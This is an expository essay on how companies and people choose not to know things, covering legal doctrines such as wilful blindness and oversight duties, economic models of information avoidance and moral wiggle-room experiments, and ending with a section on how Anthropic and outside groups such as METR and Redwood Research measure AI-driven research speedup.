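The Court said that people who are merely reckless or negligent are not wilfully blind. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. A factory manager could therefore be treated as knowing that the plant is dumping poison if they strongly suspect it and cancel a water test to avoid the result, but not if they never thought of ordering the test.

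Before 2011 some courts had taken a broader view, at least of professionals. *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* (Simon, 2004) discusses an accountant convicted of securities fraud in the 1960s who said he had only copied his client's figures into the statements he prepared. The appeals court upheld the conviction because he had skipped the checks that accountants normally make. Simon, a law professor at Columbia, concludes from such cases that courts accept weaker proof of suspicion when a person ignored a customary or readily available way of finding out. This is closer to a duty to investigate, but it depends on a profession having agreed what its members should check.

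### Adding up what employees know

Wilful blindness requires a person who suspected something. If a company divides its work finely enough, there may be no such person. The collective knowledge doctrine was an attempt to deal with that problem. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. In the Bank of New England case, a customer withdrew more than that on 31 occasions, each time using several checks that were individually below the threshold. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged it with knowingly and wilfully breaking the law.

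The instruction to add up what employees knew was about knowledge of the reporting requirement. Different employees might each have known part of it. The appeals court accepted the instruction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and should not escape liability when no single employee understood the whole.

Suppose a chemist at a paint company knows that a batch contains lead. A warehouse worker knows that the batch went to a toy factory, and someone in the legal department knows that the law forbids lead paint on toys. None of them knows that the company has broken the law. If a court adds up what they know, the company knew it was breaking the law. Otherwise, the prosecutor must find one person who knew enough to be guilty, and no one at this company did.

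Even in the Bank of New England case, prosecutors had to show that the bank acted wilfully, in addition to adding up its employees' knowledge. The court let them prove wilfulness with evidence that the organization was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Later courts have been more cautious. In 2004 a federal appeals court in a securities fraud case looked for the guilty state of mind in the individual officials responsible for a false statement, and declined to infer it from what employees knew collectively. In 2010 another appeals court threw out a fraud verdict against the government contractor SAIC because the jury instructions had allowed jurors to combine different employees' innocent knowledge. The judges objected that this would impose heavy penalties on a company where no one knew a claim was false.

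They had a point, because a large company holds so many facts that someone could later combine some of them to support almost any accusation. But their approach gives a company a reason to keep its employees from sharing what they know, which is what the 1987 court had worried about.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Company law addresses the same problem through directors' duty to keep themselves informed. For a long time, American law required little of them. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), which followed a price-fixing scandal, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Delaware's decisions matter more than other states' because many large American companies are incorporated there.

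Chancellor William Allen, a Delaware judge, departed from this in the *Caremark* case of 1996. He wrote that directors must make sure the company has information and reporting systems good enough to bring them appropriate information in time. Simon points out that this was dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the principle ten years later. Directors are now liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up but consciously ignore what comes through it.

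Shareholders hardly ever won such cases, because a court has to find that the directors acted in bad faith. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could at least get past the first stage. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Over several years, managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

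Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court did not think that was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, so the directors had to try in good faith to monitor it. The court allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to continue, and the parties later settled.

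GM's board and the Wells Fargo directors both had reporting systems, although GM's board received its safety data as totals and the Wells Fargo directors asked for one figure and accepted a different one. Because they had these systems, a plaintiff would have had to show that they knowingly ignored warnings, which is much harder than showing that a board never discussed a subject.

In January 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must gather information within their own area of responsibility and pass serious warnings upward. This matters for plausible deniability because officers usually decide what a board hears. The rule would have fit the case of Carrie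 Tolstedt, who kept bad news about sales practices from Wells Fargo's board, if it had existed a decade earlier.

The shareholders' claims against the McDonald's directors failed, because the directors had responded to the warnings once they received them.

### Simon's two kinds of bureaucracy

Simon connects these changes in the law with a change in how companies are run. He argues that evasive ignorance belongs to an older type of business, which he calls the Ambivalent Bureaucracy. Such a company formally has a hierarchy, narrow roles and rules, but its senior managers know too little about the work to write adequate rules or check whether people follow them. An informal order based on personal loyalty therefore supplements the rules. Employees try to satisfy their boss's unspoken wishes and avoid learning anything that would oblige them to report the boss.

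Simon thinks some of this is habit, but it can also be a strategy. Senior managers pay a subordinate for a narrow result such as sales, leave the methods to him, forbid illegal methods in writing and then never check. The subordinate bears most of the legal risk, and he will accept it for a modest reward because he is usually poorer than the people above him and has less to lose. But managers who refuse to watch their subordinates can't stop them from being reckless or incompetent. Simon gives the Watergate burglars as an example. When the treasurer of Nixon's campaign asked why one of them needed $83,000, the finance chairman told him, "I do not want to know and you do not want to know."

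The traditional law of intentional wrongs rewarded this behavior, because a plaintiff or prosecutor usually had to prove what a manager knew and what he had told others to do.

Simon's main example is Enron, which collapsed in 2001. After an employee, Sherron Watkins, warned of improper accounting, Enron had its usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the deals in question. The lawyers decided not to second-guess the accountants. They interviewed ten people, mostly senior, and did not ask the board members how carefully they had reviewed the deals, although that review was the main safeguard against self-dealing. Simon suggests the lawyers may have been afraid of learning that the review was inadequate. He can't prove this, and lawyers don't casually interrogate the directors of a major client. But he doubts anyone could have judged the quality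 of the review from documents alone.

His other Enron example resembles Google's hold notices. In October 2001 Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, emailed a colleague to suggest that he remind the Enron team of the firm's policy on keeping documents. The ten-page policy gave conflicting instructions about what to keep and what to destroy. Within days the team had shredded more than 3,500 pounds of paper. Temple said she had only wanted people to follow the policy. Simon thinks she may have been hinting that the team should destroy documents, or may have been unsure of the rules and reluctant to commit herself.

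Simon also explains why a company might prefer a vague policy. Nobody knows in advance which documents will be harmful, and a written rule to destroy harmful ones would look terrible in court. If the policy leaves the choice to employees who understand what the company would like, they tend to destroy the harmful documents, and the author of the policy can blame them. Google likewise left each recipient of a hold notice to decide which chats to keep. The legal risk in such cases is hard to predict. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, but in 2005, after Simon wrote, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

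Simon contrasts this with the Self-Conscious Bureaucracy, in which people constantly measure their work, write down how they do it and revise their methods. One of its maxims is "Say what you do, and do what you say." Such a company can't easily tolerate selective ignorance, because managers who don't know whether high sales come from a good product or from bribes to purchasing agents also don't know whether to invest in the product.

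In his account, the law was changing in the same direction. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its reports. It also makes them responsible for designing controls that bring important information to them, which makes it harder for them to claim that nobody told them. The company must have a channel for anonymous complaints about its accounts. Its lawyers must report evidence of serious violations to a senior officer, and to independent directors if the officer does not respond properly.

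Lawyers resisted the part that applied to them, and many wanted a duty to report only what they actually knew, with no duty to inquire. They lost that argument but gained an exception. A lawyer need not go further if the board has approved hiring a second lawyer, who then finds that the company has a "colorable" (non-frivolous) defense. Simon objects that almost any company could find a lawyer to write that, and that the board would never have to hear the original warning.

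More than twenty years later, Simon's account of the old model has proved more accurate than his expectation that it would fade. Wells Fargo was subject to Sarbanes-Oxley throughout its scandal, yet it still combined high sales goals, independent divisions and weak central monitoring, much as he had described. Simon did call the new model a tendency that might not suit every industry. He also noted that Enron had advertised itself as the most modern kind of company.

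Google is a harder case for Simon, because he expected measurement and written records to develop together. Google's business depends on extensive measurement, yet its employees avoided putting their reasons on record. A company can apparently collect data about its products very well and still keep sensitive discussions of its own conduct off paper. Simon's business argument explains why managers want information, but not why they would want a written record that they had it.

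### A lawful figure that nobody calculates

The rules described so far mostly apply to people who ignored a suspected wrong or set up no way of hearing about one. They don't seem to cover a company that never calculates a number, such as the average time customers wait for someone to answer the phone, if that number would not reveal anything illegal.

Wilful blindness doesn't apply to this company. Its managers may well believe that the average is high, and may even have canceled a survey to avoid finding out, but there is no offense that this knowledge would help prove. Collective knowledge fails for the same reason. Even if a court combined what the supervisors of three call centers know and treated the company as knowing three sets of waiting times, somebody would still have to calculate the average. Courts that hesitate to combine facts employees actually had are unlikely to treat a company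 as knowing a result that no employee ever reached.

The duty of oversight looks more promising, since it requires directors to seek information before anything goes wrong, but Delaware's courts have mostly limited it to legal compliance. In 2009 shareholders complained that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court dismissed those claims because failing to recognize a business risk is different from failing to prevent illegal conduct. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' networks. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors broke any law or acted in bad faith. Directors are therefore not necessarily liable for failing to measure something, even if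 it is vital to the company.

Some cases count against the claim that the law ignores missing figures. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, without any study of what the company was worth. That is close to liability for failing to calculate a lawful number. But the duty arose because the directors were making a particular decision on behalf of shareholders, and it lost much of its force the next year, when Delaware let companies release directors from paying damages for carelessness.

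Negligence law goes further when someone gets hurt, because ignorance is no excuse even if the company suspected nothing. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, against asbestos manufacturers. It held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific knowledge about its products and test them, so the companies could not defend themselves by saying they had never looked. The rule still requires an injury, a victim who sues, and a plausible argument that testing would have prevented the harm. A company's ignorance of its own efficiency may never meet those conditions.

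Legislators can also order a company to measure something. Simon cites a survey that found about 25 laws requiring some form of risk analysis, and Sarbanes-Oxley makes companies assess their own financial controls and identify significant weaknesses. But each law covers only what legislators thought to include, and companies remain free not to measure the rest.

Other laws encourage companies to look for violations without requiring it. Federal sentencing guidelines reduce the fine for a convicted company that had an effective program for detecting violations, and several states give some protection to firms that find, report and correct their own environmental violations. Neither rewards a company for measuring something lawful. Simon also concedes that harsh and erratic liability can make even law-abiding firms hesitate to be transparent about their operations.

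A missing figure is most likely to cause legal trouble when the company has said something that depends on it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not violate a central part of the federal rule against securities fraud, but a half-truth can. A company that has never estimated its customers' waiting times may say nothing about them, but if it tells investors that waits are short, the investors can ask in court what basis it had for the claim. A promise to act once a figure passes a certain level can cause similar trouble. People who relied on the promise might argue that the company implicitly agreed to track the figure, but they would have to persuade a court that the company's words created that duty.

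## Models and experiments: when not knowing pays

Economists and legal scholars set out what a firm would gain and lose by learning something, and ask when a purely self-interested firm would choose not to look. Their work addresses whether staying ignorant was a good bet for a company at the outset, which investigations and lawsuits can't show. Experimenters have tested parts of this reasoning on people choosing between small sums of money.

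### Information for someone acting alone

Suppose a farmer has to choose between two crops. Barley earns her 6 whatever the weather. Rice earns 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast she can expect 6 from barley and 5 from rice, so she plants barley. With a perfect forecast she plants rice before wet years and barley before dry ones, and averages 8, so the forecast is worth 2 to her.

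A less reliable forecast would be worth less than 2 but never less than 0, because she could always ignore it and plant barley. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that a rational person can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision, although a particular piece of it may mislead her.

The proof assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows. Suppose her landlord charges 5 extra whenever she has seen a forecast of rain. She now earns 5 in wet years and 6 in dry ones, an average of 5.5, and would do better without the forecast. Ignoring it doesn't help, because the landlord charges her for having seen it. Regulators, courts and customers can put a firm in the same position.

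### A firm that others judge by what it knew

Suppose a firm could measure how much dust its factory releases. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Measuring costs 2 and helps managers waste less material, which saves 10. There is a 40 percent chance that the dust is harmful. If the firm measures and finds that the dust is harmful, it must install filters and compensate its neighbors, at a cost of 50. If it never measures, it has no such duties. But if the dust is harmful, there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will eventually establish this and make the firm pay 60.

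| Situation | Result of measuring | Result of staying ignorant | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 − 2 − 0.4 × 50 = −12 | −0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = −4.8 | Ignorance |
| Later penalty rises from 60 to 200 | −12 | −0.4 × 0.2 × 200 = −16 | Measuring |
| Chance of discovery rises from 20 to 60 percent | −12 | −0.4 × 0.6 × 60 = −14.4 | Measuring |

Without the duties, measuring would earn the firm 8. The firm gives up that 8 and accepts an expected penalty of 4.8 to avoid duties that would cost 20 on average.

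Measuring brings the firm a benefit b at a cost c. With probability p the result is bad, and the firm then has duties that cost D. If the firm doesn't measure, outsiders discover a bad result with probability q and impose a penalty L. The firm does better to measure when b − c > p(D − qL). The left side is the ordinary business value of the information, and the right side is the extra legal cost of having it. With the figures above, the firm will measure only if qL is more than 30.

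The owners would measure if they thought the chance of a bad result was below about 21 percent, so a firm that declines may suspect a bad result. But a firm also declines if the measurement isn't worth the price. If measuring the dust cost 12, no sensible owner would pay for it, even in a country without environmental law. An outsider therefore can't infer much from a missing measurement without some idea of what it would have cost and how useful it would have been.

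The firm could also measure and hide a bad result. If outsiders were no more likely to discover a hidden result than one nobody had looked for, and the penalty were the same, hiding would earn 10 − 2 − 4.8 = 3.2, more than either other choice. Ignorance is a sensible strategy only because hiding is riskier. Employees can leak a result, a court can order the firm to hand it over, and the penalty for concealing a known danger is usually heavier. If outsiders discovered 60 percent of hidden bad results and imposed a penalty of 200 each time, hiding would earn 10 − 2 − 48 = −40.

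A firm's managers may weigh the cost of ignorance differently from its owners. Suppose the penalty for ignorance is 200, which gives ignorance an expected cost of 16. Measuring costs 12, so it ought to be worthwhile. But if the manager who decides thinks there is an even chance that he will have left before the penalty arrives, his expected cost of ignorance is only 8, while measuring still costs 12 now. Heavier penalties on the company may not change his mind.

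### When silence is believable

So far the outsiders have accepted that a firm that reports no measurement doesn't know its own quality. In practice they may wonder whether it is hiding something. If everyone knew that every firm had measured its quality and could prove the result, the best firms would publish, and outsiders would value the silent ones at the average of those left. The better firms among these would then publish too, until only the worst had any reason to stay silent.

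Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this process stops early if outsiders aren't sure a firm has anything to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. Suppose that firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each manager has learned his firm's value with probability k. A manager who knows the value publishes it if it is above some threshold t. A silent firm is then one of two things:

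- a firm whose manager doesn't know, with probability 1 − k and an average value of 1/2;
- a firm whose manager is hiding a value below t, with probability kt and an average value of t/2.

Investors can't tell which, so they price every silent firm at the average of the mixture. A manager whose firm is worth exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and accepting that price, which gives

t = [(1 − k)/2 + kt²/2] / [(1 − k) + kt], or kt²/2 + (1 − k)t − (1 − k)/2 = 0.

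If half of all managers know their firm's value, t is about 0.41. If 90 percent know, it falls to about 0.24, so informed managers can hide only fairly bad news. If all of them know, t is zero and nobody can hide anything.

Firms that really don't know therefore provide cover for those that do, and investors undervalue them as a result. When 90 percent of managers are informed, about two in three silent firms are hiding something, and investors price an ignorant firm at 0.24 even though it is worth 0.5 on average. Such a firm would like to prove its ignorance, but it is hard to prove that nobody in a company knows something.

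In this model, managers learn the value by chance. If firms can choose whether to find out, and outsiders know that finding out is easy, outsiders should assume that nearly every firm either knows the value or has a reason for not wanting to know it. Plausible deniability is most useful to a firm when the measurement is difficult enough that a well-run company might honestly not have it.

### Laws that discourage looking

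In the dust example, a higher penalty could make the firm measure. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, described how a higher penalty can instead discourage a firm from monitoring its employees. An American company can be criminally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job. Monitoring them prevents some crimes but also produces evidence of the others, which prosecutors may obtain.

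An invented company has ten employees a year who would commit fraud if nobody watched them. The authorities detect one fraud in ten and fine the company 5 million dollars for each, so it expects to pay 5 million. If it monitors its staff, the number of frauds falls to six, but its own records raise the detection rate to three in ten. It then expects to pay 9 million, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine widens the gap, because the company would expect to pay 10 million in fines without monitoring and 18 million with it. In the dust example, the penalty for ignorance applied only to a firm that hadn't looked, whereas here the company faces the same fine whether or not it monitors, and is fined more often if it does.

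A lower fine for companies that monitor and report would solve this. At 2 million per fraud, the monitoring company would expect to pay 3.6 million. Arlen discussed this remedy, among others, and federal sentencing guidelines already work partly this way. Her argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how many companies monitor less than they otherwise would.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, made a related argument about chemicals. People who say that a product made them ill normally have to prove that it can cause their illness, which takes scientific studies. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do these studies, but they cost money and may produce evidence that lets its customers sue. If the manufacturer doesn't do them, injured customers will probably lose for lack of proof. In the terms used above, a firm that doesn't test lowers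 q, the chance that anyone will ever establish the harm.

Courts have held that manufacturers must test their products, as in the asbestos case of 1973, but that duty doesn't help a customer who can't prove what caused an illness. Asbestos was unusual because some of the diseases it causes are rare in people who haven't breathed it, so doctors could link them to asbestos without the companies' help. Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that had skipped basic safety tests would have to show that its product had not caused the harm.

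The argument is weaker for products such as new medicines, which companies must test before selling. It also leaves out commercial reasons for testing, since a company that learns of a danger early can change the product before selling millions. Like Arlen's, it depends on the assumption that managers calculate, which Vaughan questioned. The experiments offer more basic evidence on whether people avoid free information because it would oblige them to act.

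### Hidden payoffs

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the experiment that most later studies copy. Each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see both people's payoffs, 74 percent chose B, according to the summary in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013).

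In another version, participants still knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but the stranger's payments had an even chance of being swapped, which would make A better for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out for free, and 44 percent didn't. Of those who didn't click, 86 percent chose A, compared with 25 percent of those who clicked and learned that their interests conflicted with the stranger's. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (2025) reports that when there was a conflict, 63 percent chose selfishly in this version, compared with 26 percent when everything was visible.

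Someone who cared about the stranger's money would have clicked, and someone who cared only about their own would have chosen A in the open version too. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. By clicking, participants might learn that they ought to give up a dollar, and some preferred not to find out. Participants were also less generous in another version, where a computer could cut in and make the choice, and the stranger couldn't tell whether the participant or the computer had made it.

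Spiekermann and a colleague offer a kinder interpretation. Some participants may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would then have a real preference for fairness and still have a reason not to click.

The original samples were small, with 19 people choosing in the open version and 32 in the hidden one, but later studies support the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it under double-blind conditions, where participants had less reason to try to impress the experimenters. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided it.

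*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 published studies with 3,332 participants. Overall, 45 percent of participants stayed ignorant, but the share ranged from 16 to 73 percent between studies. Fewer people avoid information when it is cheaper to get or when fairness costs them less, and more do so under time pressure. Small changes to the screen also affected the rate in a 2014 experiment by Grossman. Ignorance was most common when people stayed ignorant by doing nothing, less common when they had to choose either way, and least common when they had to act to avoid the information.

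Grossman and Hua note that people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. This is some of the best evidence that part of the avoidance is strategic and not just laziness. They also list studies that failed to find the effect, including studies of Norwegian participants, of donations and of relationships of trust. Nobody has a consistent explanation for these failures.

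### How much of it is an excuse

Staying ignorant and then taking the $6 is weak evidence of selfishness. Without the click, A and B each give the stranger $3 on average, so the only difference the participant knows of is the extra dollar that A pays them. Even someone who ignored the button out of boredom would sensibly choose A. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) argues for this reason that the meta-analysis was premature in attributing ignorance mainly to selfishness.

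They had 878 online participants divide money in three settings, each with an open and a hidden version. In the first, participants could keep money or give it to a charity. In the second, they divided money between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In the third, they again divided money between two charities, but one option was simply better, so nobody had a difficult choice to avoid. An excuse for selfishness was useful only in the first setting, where participants could keep the money.

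About 23 percent of participants stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, and 20 percent did when they had to be fair to two charities. Even in the third setting, where they gained nothing by not knowing, 13 percent didn't look.

tho Pesch and colleagues then followed individuals across the settings. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only 21 percent fitted the excuse-seeking pattern fully. These people looked in the other two settings, gave generously when they could see the consequences, and kept the money when they could avoid seeing them. A third ignored the information in all three settings, which suggests inattention. Another 19 percent ignored it only when there was a difficult choice to make. Most of the rest would have kept the money either way, so the information may have been irrelevant to them.

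The 21 percent is a rough estimate. The study inferred motives from behavior, and each participant made only one hidden choice per setting, so a single careless click could put someone in the wrong group. Less generous and less conscientious people were also more likely to drop out. In another experiment, *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022), participants made choices about climate change individually or by group vote. The paper reports some inattention but rejects it as the main explanation.

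In both studies, people stay ignorant for several reasons at once. The 13 percent is perhaps the most useful number for anyone investigating a company, because it measures how often people miss free and relevant information when they gain nothing by missing it.

### Delegation and blame

Jackall's managers pushed details down to subordinates, partly to keep the right to blame them. Two groups of experimenters have tested whether this works. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Across three experiments, the recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Employers didn't have to tell agents to share less, because an agent who wants to be hired again can work out what the employer would like.

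Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured the blame directly. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a delegate and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. The decider could choose a fair division, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The decider could also leave the choice to the delegate, who gained just as much from the unfair division. Afterwards one recipient could give up a point to take as many as seven from the others. The table gives the average number of points that recipients took when the division was unfair.

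| How the unfair division came about | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider handed the choice to the delegate, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the decider had no power to choose it directly | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The decider left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who delegated lost less than a third as much to punishment as those who chose unfairly themselves. Participants seem to have anticipated this, since the share of deciders who delegated was 17 percent when recipients could not punish and 56 percent when they could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In a ten-round version, deciders delegated more often as they gained experience, while recipients continued to blame mainly the delegates.

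Blame shifted from the decider to the delegate even though every recipient knew that the decider had passed up the chance to be fair and would profit if the delegate chose unfairly. Bartling and Fischbacher found that recipients' punishments fitted a measure of how much each person's action had raised the chance of the unfair result. By that measure, a decider who delegated bore almost no responsibility, because the delegate might have chosen fairly. A boss who picks a subordinate because he can predict what the subordinate will do deserves more blame, but the people harmed would need to know how he made the choice to blame him for it.

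People can blame even a subordinate who has no real choice. Oexl and Grossman (2012) gave an intermediary two options that were both unfair. Recipients punished the intermediary more, and the decider less, than when the decider had picked one of the unfair options directly.

Leaders can protect themselves by delegating a decision, but this protection may not extend to delegating only the announcement. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce a decision that someone else had made. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decider announced an unfair division in person. The experimenters attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

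A 2014 study by Bartling, Engl and Weber used a version of the hidden-payoff game to test whether ignorance itself reduces blame, which none of the experiments above did. Grossman and Hua cite it as evidence that ignorance can still reduce blame, although how much may depend on how observers assign responsibility.

### Jurors and risk analysis

A jury decides about real harm and can punish far more heavily than a student in an experiment who can take away seven points. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults accounts of a company whose product had killed people. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save, and had decided against the improvement. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more when it had done this analysis.

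The jurors also tended to award higher damages if the company had used a higher value for a human life. This is perverse, since a company that values lives more highly will pay for more safety. Viscusi's explanation was that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point for their own. Edward Ivey's memo had helped turn a jury against General Motors the year before Viscusi published.

This changes the dust example, which assumed that a firm could settle its liability by measuring and then doing its duty. Suppose the filters don't remove all the dust, and a firm with a written analysis still has a 20 percent chance of having to pay a jury award of 90 after a bad result. This adds an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.2 × 90 = 7.2, which lowers the payoff from measuring from −12 to −19.2. The managers' safest course may then be to improve the factory without writing down why, which leaves the company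 with a better product but no estimate of the risk.

Viscusi's participants read short summaries and knew that nobody would pay what they awarded. A real jury hears both sides and deliberates, and a judge can reduce its award, as happened to General Motors. Jurors may also object less to the analysis than to the company's decision to leave people in danger to save money. A company that analyzed a risk and then fixed it would probably fare better in court than one that never analyzed it.

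### From small stakes to firms

The percentages in these experiments don't show how many companies avoid information. Participants could press the button for free, and what it revealed was useful only for judging whether they ought to give up a dollar. A company usually has to pay for a measurement and persuade several departments to cooperate, which should make ignorance more common. But the result may also help the company run its business, which gives it a reason to look that the participants didn't have.

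The experiments also leave out the division of labor. Each participant could learn everything by pressing a button, whereas employees may lack facts because another department holds them. The experiments can show that some people avoid information that would oblige them to act, and that they need no elaborate plan to do so. But if a company's structure alone might explain why someone didn't know something, the experiments can't establish that this motive was the cause.

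Groups may decide differently from individuals, sometimes for the better. In the experiment on climate choices, people who had chosen to be informed chose selfishly least often when they voted in the largest groups. A single vote in a large group rarely decides the outcome, so people give up little by voting unselfishly. A committee might therefore approve a measurement that none of its members would have ordered alone. The experiment did not test whether a committee would keep to that decision when a bad result became expensive.

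Ignorance is also useful as an excuse only where people accept a norm that would apply to them if they knew. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) suggests that in some places taking a bribe may not seriously violate a norm, so an official there needs an excuse less. Managers who feel no obligation to act on a figure have no moral reason to avoid learning it, although they might still avoid it for legal reasons.

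The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to companies than their size, particularly for the effect of defaults. In most companies, not measuring something is the default, so staying ignorant requires no decision that an investigator could later find. If a company had routinely collected a figure and a manager who expected bad news stopped the collection, that would be stronger evidence of deliberate ignorance, because the manager would have had to act to avoid knowing.

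## What AI labs measure about their own research speedup

At least one AI company has tried to measure its research speedup. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has surveyed its staff, counted the code they produce and compared its progress with a threshold in its own safety policy. In 2026 it also let outside researchers examine its internal data. These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things.

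### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher has an idea for training a better model. Without AI, testing it takes 20 working days: eight to write the code, eight to wait for the training run, and four to plan the experiment and interpret the results. With AI, she writes the code in one day, and the other steps take as long as before.

AI may have written 90 percent of a researcher's code on a project. Its automation share for the whole project is lower because it did none of the planning. On the coding alone, she was eight times faster. If a colleague asks how much more productive AI makes her, she may say four times, since coding used to take up most of her effort. But the project took 13 days instead of 20, so it was only about 1.5 times faster.

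Her company's research speedup could be different again, because the idea may not work, or researchers who finish their code sooner may have to wait for the same computers. A firm-wide estimate also has to exclude any acceleration from hiring or extra computing power. AI's share of the code, its automation share, the speedup on one task and the staff's own estimates can all be high while the company's research speedup stays close to 1.

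### What Anthropic's staff reported

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and thought it made them 50 percent more productive. For a year earlier, they gave figures of 28 percent and 20 percent. Anthropic thought the answers roughly matched its records, in which engineers completed 67 percent more code changes per day after the company adopted its coding tool, Claude Code.

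Staff also estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. An engineer might spend an hour building a data dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but she has saved that time only if she would have built it anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that productivity is hard to measure and that people may misjudge their own.

The surveys Anthropic used to judge risk were much smaller. Its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the risk report containing this judgment and objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which matters when each person is 6 percent of the sample.

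METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported this conclusion. Its more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers won't learn how much AI has sped up their work.

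In March 2026 Anthropic polled about 130 staff on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, and their median estimate of their productivity gain was near 4x. In the model's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result fitted its own experience of the model. But it put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress.

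Both statements can be true, but outsiders had little to help them reconcile the two. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, complains that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity, what it had asked or how long people had spent answering. A fourfold gain could mean, for example, that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim if some of that work was hardly worth doing. The Redwood author guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as having everybody work 1.55 times as fast.

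METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, most of them outside the big AI companies, to test how much the wording of the question matters. The median worker said the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR considers value the better measure of what someone contributes to research. It guesses that Anthropic's staff may have been thinking of how long their current tasks would take by hand, which would inflate their answers.

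Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about an experiment METR ran in early 2025. In that experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

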